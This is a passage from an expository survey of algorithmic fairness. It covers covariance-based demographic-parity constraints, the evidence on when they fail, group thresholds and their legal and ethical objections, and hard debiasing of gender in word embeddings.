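Their first experiment used artificial data so that they could control how strongly the outcome was related to Z. They generated 4,000 people with two features, which clustered around (2, 2) for people with positive outcomes and (−2, −2) for those with negative outcomes. To assign Z, they rotated each person's features by an angle and made Z = 1 more likely when the rotated point looked like a positive case. A smaller angle made Z more strongly related to the outcome.

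The table gives the results for logistic regression from Zafar and colleagues' longer paper.

| Angle | Constraint | Accuracy | Selected, Z = 0 | Selected, Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | None | 87% | 33% | 74% |
| 45° | Looser | 82% | 44% | 62% |
| 45° | Tighter | 74% | 50% | 51% |
| 22.5° | None | 87% | 21% | 87% |
| 22.5° | Looser | 71% | 38% | 62% |
| 22.5° | Tighter | 60% | 47% | 46% |

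The constraint rotated the decision boundary, and rotated it further when the bound was tighter or the link with Z was stronger. It brought the selection rates within one percentage point of each other in both datasets, but in the second, accuracy fell to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The outcome and Z in that dataset depended on nearly the same combination of features, so removing the information about Z also removed most of the information about the outcome.

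Even a bound of zero can leave a gap between the groups' selection rates. On a more complicated dataset with the stronger link, a kernel support vector machine trained under this bound selected 45% of one group and 37% of the other, and the constraint lowered its accuracy from 94% to 56%.

### Tests on income and bank data

The Adult dataset has 45,222 people and 14 features, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Sex is the protected attribute. The Bank dataset has 41,188 people and 20 features, and the task is to predict whether a client will subscribe to a term deposit. The protected attribute is whether the client is between 25 and 60. Zafar and colleagues trained on a random 70% of each dataset and tested on the rest, repeated this five times, and averaged the results.

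Without a constraint, logistic regression put 8% of women and 26% of men in the high-income class, so the rate for women was about 31% of the rate for men. On the bank data, it predicted that 6% of clients aged 25 to 60 would subscribe, compared with 25% of younger and older clients. As Zafar and colleagues tightened the covariance bound, the rates converged on both the training and test data.

The paper describes the loss of accuracy as often small. The starting accuracies were 84.6% on Adult and 91.1% on Bank, but predicting "no" for everyone would be right for 75.2% and 88.7% of people. On Bank, the classifier therefore gains only 2.4 percentage points over that baseline, and a drop of one point would give up about 40% of the gain.

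They compared the covariance constraint with two other methods. Preferential sampling, by Kamiran and Calders (2010), moves or duplicates training examples near the boundary until the groups' rates match, then trains an ordinary classifier on the altered data. It performed worst and never satisfied the 80%-rule. A penalty method by Kamishima and colleagues (2011) did about as well as the covariance constraint, slightly worse on Adult and slightly better on Bank, but it uses Z to make decisions. In the longer paper, they also tested setting a separate cutoff for each group, which gave the best trade-off but also uses Z to make decisions.

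Zafar and colleagues also recorded whose predictions changed. On Adult, all the classifiers moved some men out of the positive class and some women into it. On Bank, they reached parity by moving clients from the favored younger and older groups out of the positive class, without moving anyone aged 25 to 60 into it, because this reduced accuracy the least. Zafar and colleagues point out that a bank would rather find new subscribers than lose existing ones.

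The versions that limit the loss can avoid this. With a limit on the total loss, the classifier moved some people into the positive class and others out of it. When Zafar and colleagues required everyone in the favored group who already had a positive prediction to keep it, the classifier added people from both groups to the positive class, but it lost more accuracy for the same p%-rule.

The method also made the rates for most racial groups in the Adult data nearly equal. The rate for the category "Other" did not fully converge, because its 353 people were too few to estimate the covariance reliably.

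### Why zero covariance is not independence

As the first section showed, groups with equal average scores can have very different selection rates. If four men score −1, −1, −1 and +3, and four women score +1, +1, +1 and −3, both groups average zero, but the firm selects 25% of the men and 75% of the women.

Changing the intercept can widen, narrow or reverse the gap. If everyone gets two more points, the firm selects all the men and 75% of the women. If everyone gets two fewer, it selects 25% of the men and none of the women. The covariance is zero in all three cases, since adding the same number to every score doesn't change the difference between the averages. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, prove that the constraint never depends on the intercept. A firm that adjusts its cutoff after training, for instance because it has fewer interview slots, therefore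 needs to recheck its selection rates.

Lohaus and colleagues also show where the approximation enters. For a binary attribute, the exact gap in selection rates is

(1/N) Σᵢ [(zᵢ − z̄) / (z̄(1 − z̄))] · 1[θ·xᵢ > 0],

where the last factor is 1 for people with positive scores and 0 for everyone else. Zafar and colleagues' constraint replaces that factor with the score itself. In the exact formula, someone barely above the boundary counts as much as someone far above it, but in the covariance the second person counts for much more.

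A few extreme scores can therefore offset many ordinary ones. In Zafar and colleagues' counterexample, five women are one unit below the boundary and one woman is five units above it, while ten men are split evenly around it. Both groups' scores average zero, but the classifier selects 17% of the women and 50% of the men. They note that outliers also harm other kinds of training, and that a firm might remove outliers before training.

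Outliers can also come from the weights rather than the data. Suppose that men again average two points more than women on a test, and that 4% of the women attended a women's college. A 50-point bonus for attending it would raise the women's average score by two points and bring the covariance to zero. With a cutoff of 6 points, the firm would select 50% of the men and about 6% of the women, most of whom attended that college. The constraint permits such a large bonus, but training would rarely choose it because it would fit the past outcomes badly.

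Differences in spread can make selection rates unequal even without extreme cases. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with a mean 2 below the boundary, but the standard deviation is 1 in one group and 2 in the other, the firm selects 2.3% of the first and 15.9% of the second. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) proposes a further constraint that makes the spread of the scores similar in both groups. That constraint isn't convex, and a standard convex approximation did not consistently improve fairness.

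*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) collects counterexamples from several other studies and attributes the problem to people whose data lie far from the decision boundary. In one of these studies, adding a single extreme point to a synthetic dataset shifted the boundary greatly.

### How often the constraint fails on real data

Lohaus and colleagues tested the constraint on six datasets with the bound set to zero, repeating each experiment ten times. They used a linear classifier and one with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can draw curved boundaries. The table gives the average gap in selection rates on test data, in percentage points.

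| Data | Linear, no constraint | Linear, constrained | RBF, no constraint | RBF, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (celebrity photos) | 25 | 21 | 20 | 17 |
| Adult (income) | 25 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Dutch census | 17 | 3 | 16 | 13 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 20 | 3 | 20 | 12 |
| Communities and Crime | 65 | 15 | 67 | 45 |
| German credit | 5 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The linear classifier came within three points of parity on three datasets, but on Adult it did so by giving everyone the same prediction. Zafar and colleagues had found only a modest loss of accuracy on Adult, but Lohaus and colleagues left out several features, including education and capital gains. On CelebA, where the classifier uses other attributes of a photo to predict whether the person is smiling, the constraint reduced the difference in average scores from 0.51 to 0.02 but barely changed the gap in selection rates.

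The flexible classifier did worse on most of the datasets. Lohaus and colleagues explain that a flexible model can equalize the averages by greatly changing a few people's scores, while leaving most decisions unchanged. Penalizing complexity more heavily reduces this problem. When they chose the penalty based on fairness as well as accuracy, most of the failures disappeared, though the linear classifier still failed on CelebA.

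SearchFair, the method Lohaus and colleagues propose, measures the actual gap in selection rates. It adds a penalty to the loss, weighted by λ, that pushes the selection rates in one direction. With λ = 0 the classifier favors one group, and with a large enough λ it favors the other. Lohaus and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the gap changes continuously with λ, so some value in between gives a gap of zero. SearchFair finds that value by repeatedly halving the interval between the two values of λ.

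SearchFair left gaps of at most seven points on all six datasets. But on Adult, Compas, and Communities and Crime, it achieved parity by making the linear classifier nearly useless. Its error rate was within about a point of the rate for giving everyone the same prediction. On CelebA and the Dutch census data, the error rate rose by only three or four points.

*Fair and Accurate Regression* finds that enforcing the exact constraint tends to leave many people very close to the boundary, so slight changes in the data can move them across it and break parity. A classifier that satisfies the p%-rule perfectly in training may therefore fail it on new applicants.

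### Other penalties and constraints

Kamishima and colleagues add a penalty to the loss of a logistic regression instead of imposing a constraint. The penalty is the mutual information between the prediction and Z, multiplied by a number that sets its importance. Unlike zero covariance, zero mutual information implies independence. However, the problem is no longer convex, because a non-constant convex function of the weights must grow without limit in some direction, and the mutual information can never exceed the initial uncertainty about Z.

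*Fairness-aware Classification* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2018) keeps the problem convex by using one approximation for the upper limit on the gap and another for the lower limit. It also derives bounds that guarantee a chosen level of parity. But Lohaus and colleagues found that the two limits often conflict. In one example, no classifier could satisfy both unless the permitted gap was more than 113 percentage points, and a real gap can't exceed 100.

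Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, constrain the selection rates themselves. This constraint is not convex for ordinary classifiers, so they let the final classifier choose at random among several of them. If one classifier selects 50% of men and 30% of women, and another selects 30% of men and 50% of women, choosing between them with equal probability selects 40% of each group on average. Blending two such mixtures gives another mixture whose rates are averages of theirs, so the problem becomes convex.

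The procedure alternates between training a classifier with adjusted penalties and raising the penalties for whichever constraint the classifier violated. For example, if the classifier selects too few women, the procedure might add a penalty of 0.2 errors for each man selected and subtract 0.2 for each woman selected. Rejecting a man who would do the job well then has a penalty of 1 and selecting him has a penalty of 0.2, so the wrong decision adds 0.8 more than the right one. This difference is 1.2 for a good female worker or an unsuitable man, and 0.8 for an unsuitable woman. Any learning method that accepts weighted examples can use these differences as weights, and Z affects only the weights.

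The procedure updates the penalties by exponentiated gradient, which multiplies each penalty by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the constraint violation. Agarwal and colleagues used it with logistic regression and boosted decision trees. On the training data, the classifiers achieved the best available trade-offs between error and disparity.

The constraint limits how far each group's selection rate may be from the overall rate. The gap between two groups can therefore be twice the limit, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standard descriptions of bias mitigation methods, points out. A firm that wants a gap of at most 10 percentage points should set the limit to 5.

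Because the choice is random, two applicants with identical records can get different decisions, which would be hard to explain to them. The firm also has to store every model in the mixture. *FIFA* (2022) notes that this is often impractical for large models, so people tend to use a simpler version that tries a grid of costs and keeps a single classifier. That avoids the randomness, but a single classifier may not achieve a trade-off that a mixture can.

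### Exact and relaxed parity in work from 2026

*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends Agarwal and colleagues' method from yes-or-no decisions to predictions with more than two classes. It can also impose several definitions of fairness, whereas people normally use the original with one.

Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, address the case in which nobody has recorded Z. They cluster people by features that may be related to Z and estimate each person's probability of belonging to each cluster. They then subtract from every feature the part that these probabilities predict, and train a logistic regression with a penalty on the correlation between its predictions and the estimated groups. They report much smaller disparities with a modest loss of accuracy on datasets including Adult and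 Compas.

However, the clusters may not correspond to sex or race, and a firm with no record of Z can't check. One of Lin and Booth's options is to choose the feature whose clusters show the smallest difference in average outcomes. A feature unrelated to Z could show a small difference only because its clusters don't separate the real groups. Since the penalty is again a correlation, it would not guarantee equal selection rates even if the clusters matched those groups.

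Generali Lince and colleagues adjust numerical predictions, such as salaries or grades, after training. Their method balances the squared change in the predictions against a measure of how much the whole distribution of predictions differs between two groups. They derive formulas for the best compromise and find that different measures lead to very different treatment of individuals.

One measure, the squared Wasserstein distance, is based on how far predictions would have to move for the two distributions to match. When the groups are the same size and the method may use Z, it pairs people who have the same rank within their groups and divides the difference between their predictions by 1 + 4λ, where λ is the weight on fairness. If a man's prediction is 22 and the woman of the same rank has 14, then λ = 0.25 halves the difference and changes their predictions to 20 and 16. As λ grows, both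 predictions approach 18.

The other measure, total variation, measures how much of the two distributions doesn't overlap, regardless of how far apart they are. Under it, the method gives some pairs of people the same prediction and leaves other people's predictions unchanged. With equal groups, merging predictions that are already close adds less error, so the largest differences tend to remain. Two regulators who ask for the same reduction in disparity could therefore get quite different results if they measure it differently.

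When the method may not use Z, it uses the probability that each person belongs to each group. Under the Wasserstein measure, predictions change more for people whose features strongly indicate one group, and stay the same for people whose features give no information about their group. Two people with the same original prediction can then receive different ones because one of them has features more typical of women. Generali Lince and colleagues state that the best fair predictor of this kind implicitly infers the protected attribute, even though Z is not among its inputs.

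## Who gains and loses under a parity constraint

Equalizing the selection rates of men and women also changes which men and which women a classifier selects. Lipton and colleagues studied this effect in disparate learning processes, their term for methods that use Z in training but not in the finished classifier, such as Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint. They raise three objections. If the other features fully encode Z, a flexible enough method can do whatever a rule that uses Z directly could do. If the features encode Z only partly, the method favors people who resemble the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it. And a rule that uses Z directly can reach the same selection rates with at least as much accuracy.

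### A simulation in which long hair gets people hired

To illustrate the second objection, Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 applicants to a firm that had always hired on experience alone. About half were women, and they averaged 5 years of experience, compared with 11 for men. An applicant had about a 5% chance of a job with 9 years of experience, a 50% chance with 10.2 years and a 99% chance with 12 years. The firm had therefore hired just over half of the men and roughly 15% of the women. Women also had longer hair, which had made no difference to past hiring.

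They trained Zafar and colleagues' classifier on 70% of these applicants and tested it on the rest. It selected women at 105% of the men's rate, close to parity, but did so by rewarding long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and selected several men with too little experience because theirs was long.

A linear classifier has few ways to satisfy the covariance constraint other than giving credit for long hair. On the simulation's scale, hair length averages 17.5 for women and 7.8 for men, a difference of 9.7. To offset the six-year difference in experience exactly, each unit of hair length must count for about 0.6 years of experience. A man with 3 years of experience and a hair length of 20 then outranks a woman with 13 years and a hair length of 2.

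Lipton and colleagues point out that these methods give developers a reason to add features, such as hair length, that predict sex but have nothing to do with the job, since such features make parity easier to reach. They acknowledge that few employers would knowingly record hair length.

Better training would not remove the problem, because the most accurate classifier of this kind also rewards resemblance. Let η(x) be the probability that someone with features x does the job well, and let

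Δ(x) = P(woman | x)/P(woman) − P(man | x)/P(man),

which is positive for features more typical of women. If women have the lower selection rate, the most accurate rule that achieves parity without using Z selects people for whom

η(x) + κΔ(x) ≥ ½,

where κ is just large enough to equalize the rates. Suppose half the applicants are women and κ is 0.1. If someone's features suggest an 80% chance of being a woman, Δ is 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2, and the person needs only a 38% chance of doing the job well. If the features suggest a 20% chance of being a woman, the person needs a 62% chance. The rule therefore turns away a woman with a 60% chance of success whose features are typical of men, and selects a man with a 40% chance whose features are typical of women.

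Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove a similar result for numerical predictions such as salaries. The best predictor under parity depends on η(x) and Δ(x), and in general it changes the order of people within a group, whereas a rule that may use Z keeps that order. They also find that a firm using the best classifiers without Z may reject an applicant under a lenient standard but accept the same applicant under a stricter one, even though it then selects fewer people.

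### Results from a graduate program and five public datasets

Lipton and colleagues studied real admissions data on about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's program at a large US university over 11 years. Faculty reviewers had marked each applicant as above the bar or not. Men and women were admitted at almost equal rates, so the researchers introduced bias by changing a quarter of the positive decisions for women to negative. They trained on half of the applications and tested on the other half. The other features, such as country of origin, areas of interest and test scores, predicted gender only weakly (AUC 0.59).

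The parity constraint was meant to correct for bias against women. Compared with an ordinary logistic regression, the constrained classifier newly rejected 43 people. Most were men, as one would expect when the women's selection rate is too low, but five were women whose features were more typical of men. Many of the people it newly admitted were men with features more typical of women.

The constraint raised the ratio of selection rates from 71.4% to at most 77.6%, so it never satisfied the 80%-rule. Lipton and colleagues compared it with group thresholds, a method that estimates everyone's probability of a positive outcome and then applies a different cutoff to each group. At the same accuracy, group thresholds reached 78.3%, which is only slightly better. More importantly, they could raise the ratio to about 100% with a loss of less than 1% in accuracy.

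Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets. In the table, the ratio is the protected group's selection rate divided by the other group's, so it can exceed 100%. The last column gives the ratio achieved by using separate thresholds for each group, when matched to the constrained classifier's accuracy.

| Data | Protected attribute | Accuracy, no constraint | Accuracy, constrained | Ratio, no constraint | Ratio, constrained | Ratio, group thresholds |
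|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Sex | 85% | 85% | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Marketing | Marital status | 89% | 89% | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | Sex | 82% | 74% | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee attrition | Marital status | 87% | 86% | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer attrition | Marital status | 80% | 79% | 49% | 84% | 100% |

The constraint worked well on the marketing data and fairly well on the customer attrition data. On the income and credit data, it slightly widened the gap between groups. The credit result is especially poor. About 78% of the customers did not default, so predicting "no default" for everyone would have been more accurate than the constrained classifier and achieved perfect parity.

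The income result is harder to interpret because Zafar and colleagues did bring the selection rates together on the same Adult data. The choice of features or settings may explain the difference. Lipton and colleagues say that they were not trying to beat one particular method and that the method's approximation explains some of the failures. Even group thresholds reached only 53% on these data, so a firm would have had to accept lower accuracy to satisfy the 80%-rule.

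### Why group thresholds are the most accurate

Lipton and colleagues' third objection rests on a proof. Let p be the true probability that an applicant has a positive outcome, given both the features and Z, and let d be 1 for those the firm selects and 0 for everyone else. The expected accuracy of the decisions is

1 − E[Y] + 2E[d · (p − ½)].

The firm can influence only the last term, to which each selected person contributes p − ½. If a parity constraint fixes the share of men and the share of women it must select, the sum is largest when the firm selects the men with the highest p and the women with the highest p. The firm therefore uses one cutoff for men and another for women.

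Any other rule with the same selection rates must reject someone above the cutoff for their sex and select someone of the same sex below it. If it selects a woman with p = 0.4 and rejects one with p = 0.6, the expected number of correct decisions about the two is 0.8. Swapping them raises this to 1.2 and leaves the selection rates unchanged. A classifier that can't use Z may be unable to make such swaps, because both the probabilities and the cutoffs depend on Z.

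Lipton and colleagues show that the result still holds if the firm can select only a fixed number of people. It also holds if the firm cannot reject anyone in the disadvantaged group whom the original classifier selected. That rule would have protected the five women in the admissions study.

The proof assumes that the firm knows the true probabilities. In practice the firm has to estimate them, and the estimates may be poor for a group with few people in the training data. Group thresholds based on bad estimates can select the wrong people, and the proof does not imply that they will beat a constrained classifier in every sample.

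The accuracy lost by withholding Z also depends on how close to parity the firm wants to get. In simulations in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024), rules with and without access to the attribute had similar error when a large gap was allowed. As the allowed gap shrank, error rose sharply for the rules without access and stayed fairly stable for the others. This is partly because a rule without access relies on a prediction of the attribute, which is sometimes wrong.

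### The argument for changing the threshold instead of the predictor

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), a separate paper from the 2025 survey of the same title. They argue that a wish for fairness should change only how people use an estimate of the outcome, for instance by setting a lower threshold for a disadvantaged group, and not how they make the estimate. They consider efforts to blind algorithms to race misleading and possibly harmful.

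Their example is college admissions. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) gives the details. The data come from a national study of students who were in school in 1988, and include 4,274 white and 469 Black students who later attended a four-year college. The aim was to predict whether a student's college grade average would fall below 2.75, which happened to about 18% of the white students and 31% of the Black students. The researchers compared three predictors:

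- one that did not use race;
- one that first adjusted high school grades, test scores and other features so that their averages were equal for Black and white students;
- one that used race.

They then simulated a college that admits the top half of students. For each predictor, they ranked Black and white students separately and admitted the highest-ranked Black students until Black students made up a chosen share of the class. At any given level of academic performance, the predictor that used race let the college admit substantially more Black students than either of the others.

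Once the lists are separate, only the order within each list matters, and adding the same number of points to every Black student's prediction would not change it. But including race in training also changes the weights on the other features, as it did in the ratings example, and with several features, this can reorder people. According to an opinion piece about the study in Inside Higher Ed, the predictor without race was less accurate because test scores and other features relate to college grades differently for Black and white students.

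*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* describes a hypothetical sales team whose managers rate men honestly but give every woman the lowest possible rating. A model that predicts future sales without data on sex will use the ratings, because they are informative about the men, and will therefore underestimate the women. A model that is given each person's sex can learn to use the ratings only for men.

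The admissions result comes from a simulation that includes only students who had enrolled somewhere. A real college has no grades for the applicants it turned away, and they may differ from the applicants it admitted in ways that no record shows. Not every study finds that leaving out race does harm. *Predicting College Freshman GPA* (Sanchez 2025) concludes that excluding race and ethnicity introduces no notable bias into predictions of first-year grades and may even make them fairer. The study comes from ACT, which sells one of the admissions tests that the study evaluates. It compares prediction quality between groups, so it doesn't contradict the finding about separate lists.

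In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (2020), Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues generalize the argument. They suppose that society values a good outcome for a disadvantaged person ψ times as much as the same outcome for anyone else. The best policy is to select people for whom ψ times the expected outcome is high enough. If ψ is 1 for men and 1.25 for women, a cutoff of 0.5 for men implies a cutoff of 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 for women. The value of ψ affects the cutoff but not the predictions, so the decision-maker has no reason to hide Z from the model or to constrain its training.

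### Objections to group thresholds

With those two cutoffs, the firm turns away a man with a 45% chance of doing the job well and invites a woman with a 42% chance. He can see that he would have got the interview if he were a woman. Anyone who thinks a decision should not depend on sex will object, however accurate the rule is. A constrained classifier at least gives the same decision to everyone with the same recorded features.

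Lipton and colleagues consider it an advantage that group thresholds are explicit. A policymaker can debate whether 0.4 and 0.5 are reasonable cutoffs, but few people could say what a covariance bound of 0.01 means for an applicant. The man with short hair whom the constrained classifier rejects also has grounds for complaint, but he is unlikely to learn of them. Lipton and colleagues still accept that treating groups differently may correct past discrimination in some settings and be discriminatory in others. They give the example of Asian students in the United States, who are overrepresented in higher education and also face discrimination there.

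The law may settle the matter for a particular firm, as Title VII probably does for US employers by banning employment test cutoffs that differ by group. In 2019, *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* expressed doubt that an admissions algorithm could lawfully use race in the way its example recommends, and the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions makes it even less likely that one could.

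A prejudiced firm with access to Z might use it to exclude people. Rambachan and colleagues argue that regulators could still let firms use any predictive feature if the firms disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule. A regulator could then check whether a firm departed from what the data support. Their proof assumes that the groups have the same average outcome once the other features are known, and that the regulator's only goal is to prevent discrimination. Without full disclosure, extra features give a prejudiced firm more ways to screen people out.

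Another objection is that group thresholds are proven optimal only for accuracy against the recorded outcome, so if the records are prejudiced, the thresholds are optimal for reproducing that prejudice. Rambachan and colleagues answer that biased records are still worth using if they contain any information about the outcome that matters. The decision-maker can predict the recorded outcome and then correct the prediction for what is known about the bias.

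Lipton and colleagues' admissions data are a case where this works. A randomly chosen quarter of the admitted women are wrongly labeled as rejected, so a good model that includes gender estimates a woman's probability of admission at 0.75 times its true value. A cutoff of 0.5 on the true probability therefore corresponds to 0.375 on the estimate. Using 0.375 for women and 0.5 for men would undo the bias exactly, and since the original admission rates were almost equal, it should also bring the rates close to parity.

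But this correction requires knowing that the share was a quarter, which an ordinary firm would not know. It also works only if the bias affected all admitted women equally. If reviewers had mainly marked down women from certain countries, a single lower cutoff would admit more women without correcting their ranking. Rambachan and colleagues also assume that people agree on which outcome matters. One of their examples of how this assumption can fail is the health algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness.

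### Whether parity is the right goal

Dwork and colleagues describe ways in which parity can fail to protect a group. A firm that dislikes a group can satisfy parity by deliberately inviting the group's weaker candidates, and later cite their poor performance as a reason to reject the group. Parity can also hold between two groups as a whole but not between subsets of them. An advertiser might show an advertisement to equal shares of both groups, but choose people likely to be interested from the first group and people unlikely to be interested from the second. Anyone who clicks on it then probably belongs to the first group.

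Hardt and colleagues describe a related problem that can arise without bad intent. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women would do a job well, and that the firm has plenty of data on men but almost none on women. It might invite 40 good male workers and 40 women chosen more or less at random, of whom about 20 would be good. Parity holds, but the firm has found 80% of the good men and only 40% of the good women. Its next model, trained on these results, would also predict that women do worse in the job.

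Another criticism of parity is that it can rule out a perfect predictor. If 50% of men and 30% of women would do the job well and the groups are the same size, selecting the same share of each group, such as 40%, gives an error rate of at least 10%. To address such losses of accuracy, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) adds the condition that no group's error may rise above its level under the original classifier. In this example, parity cannot meet that condition if the original classifier is perfect, because at least one group's error has to rise.

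Both criticisms depend on knowing who would do the job well, and Zafar and colleagues recommend parity mainly when nobody can check this. Suppose 50 men and 50 women would do well, but prejudiced recruiters recorded all 50 men and only 30 of the women as suitable. A model that copies the records perfectly satisfies equalized odds, even though it invites 50 men and 30 women. *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (2026) defends parity by arguing that such a model can count as fair under measures based on recorded outcomes, and that using them can therefore reinforce the bias.

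Parity would rule out this model, but it would not identify the 20 women the recruiters overlooked. It gives the right totals only if equal shares of men and women are suitable. If 40 of the women would do well, requiring equal rates would overcorrect for the recruiters' prejudice.

There is some evidence that parity can help find incorrect labels. *Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) changes labels where an ensemble of models most confidently predicts a different one, giving priority to changes that bring the groups' rates closer together. When the researchers added errors to labels, the method recovered the originals better than other label-correction methods did. On average, models trained on the corrected data scored 150% higher on demographic parity than models trained on the faulty labels. This test favors the method because the researchers controlled the errors.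 In real data, a difference between the groups' recorded rates may be partly or wholly genuine.

Accuracy is a poor indicator of the problem. Ceccon and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positive and negative cases that a model gets right. For logistic regression on the Adult data, changing every positive outcome among women to negative lowered balanced accuracy only from 0.77 to 0.73. On the Compas data, where the protected attribute was race, making the same change for the disadvantaged group lowered it from 0.67 to 0.55, but changing a fifth of that group's positive outcomes had no visible effect.

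Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argue that neither parity nor any similar measure can replace knowing why a gap exists. In US higher education, white students are underrepresented relative to Asian students, and Black students are underrepresented relative to white students. Parity treats both gaps as the same kind of problem, although only the second stems from discrimination against the underrepresented group. Parity also misses wrongs that involve no comparison between groups, so a judge who denies everyone parole regardless of their case would satisfy it.

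A parity constraint could also change who applies in the long run. In graduate admissions, for example, a model that must satisfy the constraint without using gender may favor fields that more women choose, such as human-computer interaction, over fields with more men, such as machine learning. Women applying in machine learning would then have a lower chance of admission, and future applicants would have a reason to avoid the fields with the fewest women.

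## Removing the gender direction from word embeddings

Parity constraints apply to a classifier's decisions, but many developers start with a ready-made word embedding, which they build into software that searches or sorts text. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine someone searching for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory has 127 student pages that differ only in the students' names. If the search engine ranks pages by the similarity of word vectors, and the vector for "John" is closer to computing terms than the vector for "Mary", John's page appears above Mary's. To prevent this, they removed gender from the vectors of words like "programmer" while keeping it in the vectors of words like "mother".

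### Stereotypes in the Google News embedding

Bolukbasi and colleagues took 26,377 frequent lower-case words and phrases from the 3 million in the Google News embedding and scaled each vector to length one. They then projected the occupation vectors onto the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he". The occupations furthest toward "she" were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian, socialite and hairdresser, and those furthest toward "he" were maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher, captain and architect.

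Ten US crowd workers rated whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The rank correlation between their ratings and the projections was 0.51, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, so the embedding matched common stereotypes moderately well. A second embedding, trained on a web crawl with a different algorithm called GloVe, put the occupations in a similar order to the first (a correlation of 0.81), so the pattern is not limited to news articles or one training method.

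The vector for "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he", which simple word counts would not have revealed. "Male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention a nurse's sex mainly when it is unexpected. But the embedding also reflects the other words that surround "nurse".

Bolukbasi and colleagues also generated analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y". They scored every pair of words by

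cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise.

A high score means x differs from y in the same direction as "she" differs from "he". The distance limit keeps the two words related in meaning. For vectors of length one, their cosine similarity must be at least 0.5. Ten workers then rated each of the 150 highest-scoring analogies. They judged 72 appropriate, such as queen–king, and 29 stereotyped, such as nurse–surgeon and sewing–carpentry.

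### Finding the gender direction

A single pair of words is a noisy guide to gender. "Man", for instance, can mean people in general, and it can be a verb. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs. Three are pronouns (she–he, her–his and herself–himself), two are relatives (mother–father and daughter–son), one is a pair of first names (Mary–John), and the rest are woman–man, girl–boy, gal–guy and female–male. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the vectors of the i-th pair, the gender direction g is the direction of length one that maximizes

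Σᵢ ((xᵢ − yᵢ)·g)².

The gender direction is the first principal component of the ten differences, the direction along which they vary most. It explained most of their variation, far more than any other component. The method also works with several directions, which together form a gender subspace.

Whether a word leans male or female can depend on which pair is used to measure it. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, measured the lean of 320 professions in the same embedding with each of the ten pairs separately. All ten gave the same direction for only about a quarter of the professions. On one measure, "surgeon" leaned male with she–he and female with woman–man. On another measure, with she–he used for both words, "surgeon" leaned male and "surgeons" leaned female.

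These results cast more doubt on the ranking of occupations, which used only she–he, than on g, which averages over the peculiarities of ten pairs. But g still depends on which pairs are chosen. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) found that researchers often reuse word lists from earlier studies in new settings, and urged them to document and evaluate their choices.

### Measuring direct and indirect bias

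Direct bias is the average size of the gender component in a set N of words that ought to be neutral:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ, summing over the words w in N.

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, it is a plain average. With c = 0, any gender component counts in full, which might suit an application where even a slight preference is unacceptable. For 327 occupations and c = 1, direct bias was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues take this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. But a random direction in 300 dimensions would give about 0.05, so the typical occupation has only a slight gender component, and the striking cases are at the extremes.

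For the indirect bias between two neutral words w and v, let w⊥ = w − (w·g)g be w without its gender component, and v⊥ the same for v. The measure β is the share of the two words' similarity that disappears when both lose that component and return to length one:

β(w, v) = [w·v − (w⊥·v⊥)/(‖w⊥‖ ‖v⊥‖)] / (w·v).

β, the share of two words' similarity that comes from the gender direction, was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball" and 35% for "waitress" and "softball". It was −1% for "pitcher" and "softball", since pitchers play softball. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) builds on β by counting how many of a word's nearest neighbors have a β above some threshold.

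Both measures detect only bias along g. Once a procedure has removed the component along g from a set of word vectors, their direct bias is zero, and so is β for any two of them, even if the vectors still contain other traces of gender.

### Neutralize and equalize

Bolukbasi and colleagues call their main procedure hard debiasing. It has four steps.

1. Find g from the ten pairs.
2. List the words that are gender-specific by definition. They searched dictionary definitions for words such as "female" and "husband", then went through the results by hand and kept 218 words. To cover all 3 million entries, they trained a linear classifier on this list, which extended it to 6,449 words. Every other word counts as neutral.
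3. Neutralize each neutral word by subtracting its gender component and rescaling the rest to length one: w becomes w⊥/‖w⊥‖.
4. Equalize pairs such as grandmother and grandfather. Take the pair's average μ and remove its gender component to get ν = μ − (μ·g)g. The new vectors are ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g and ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g, which differ only along g.

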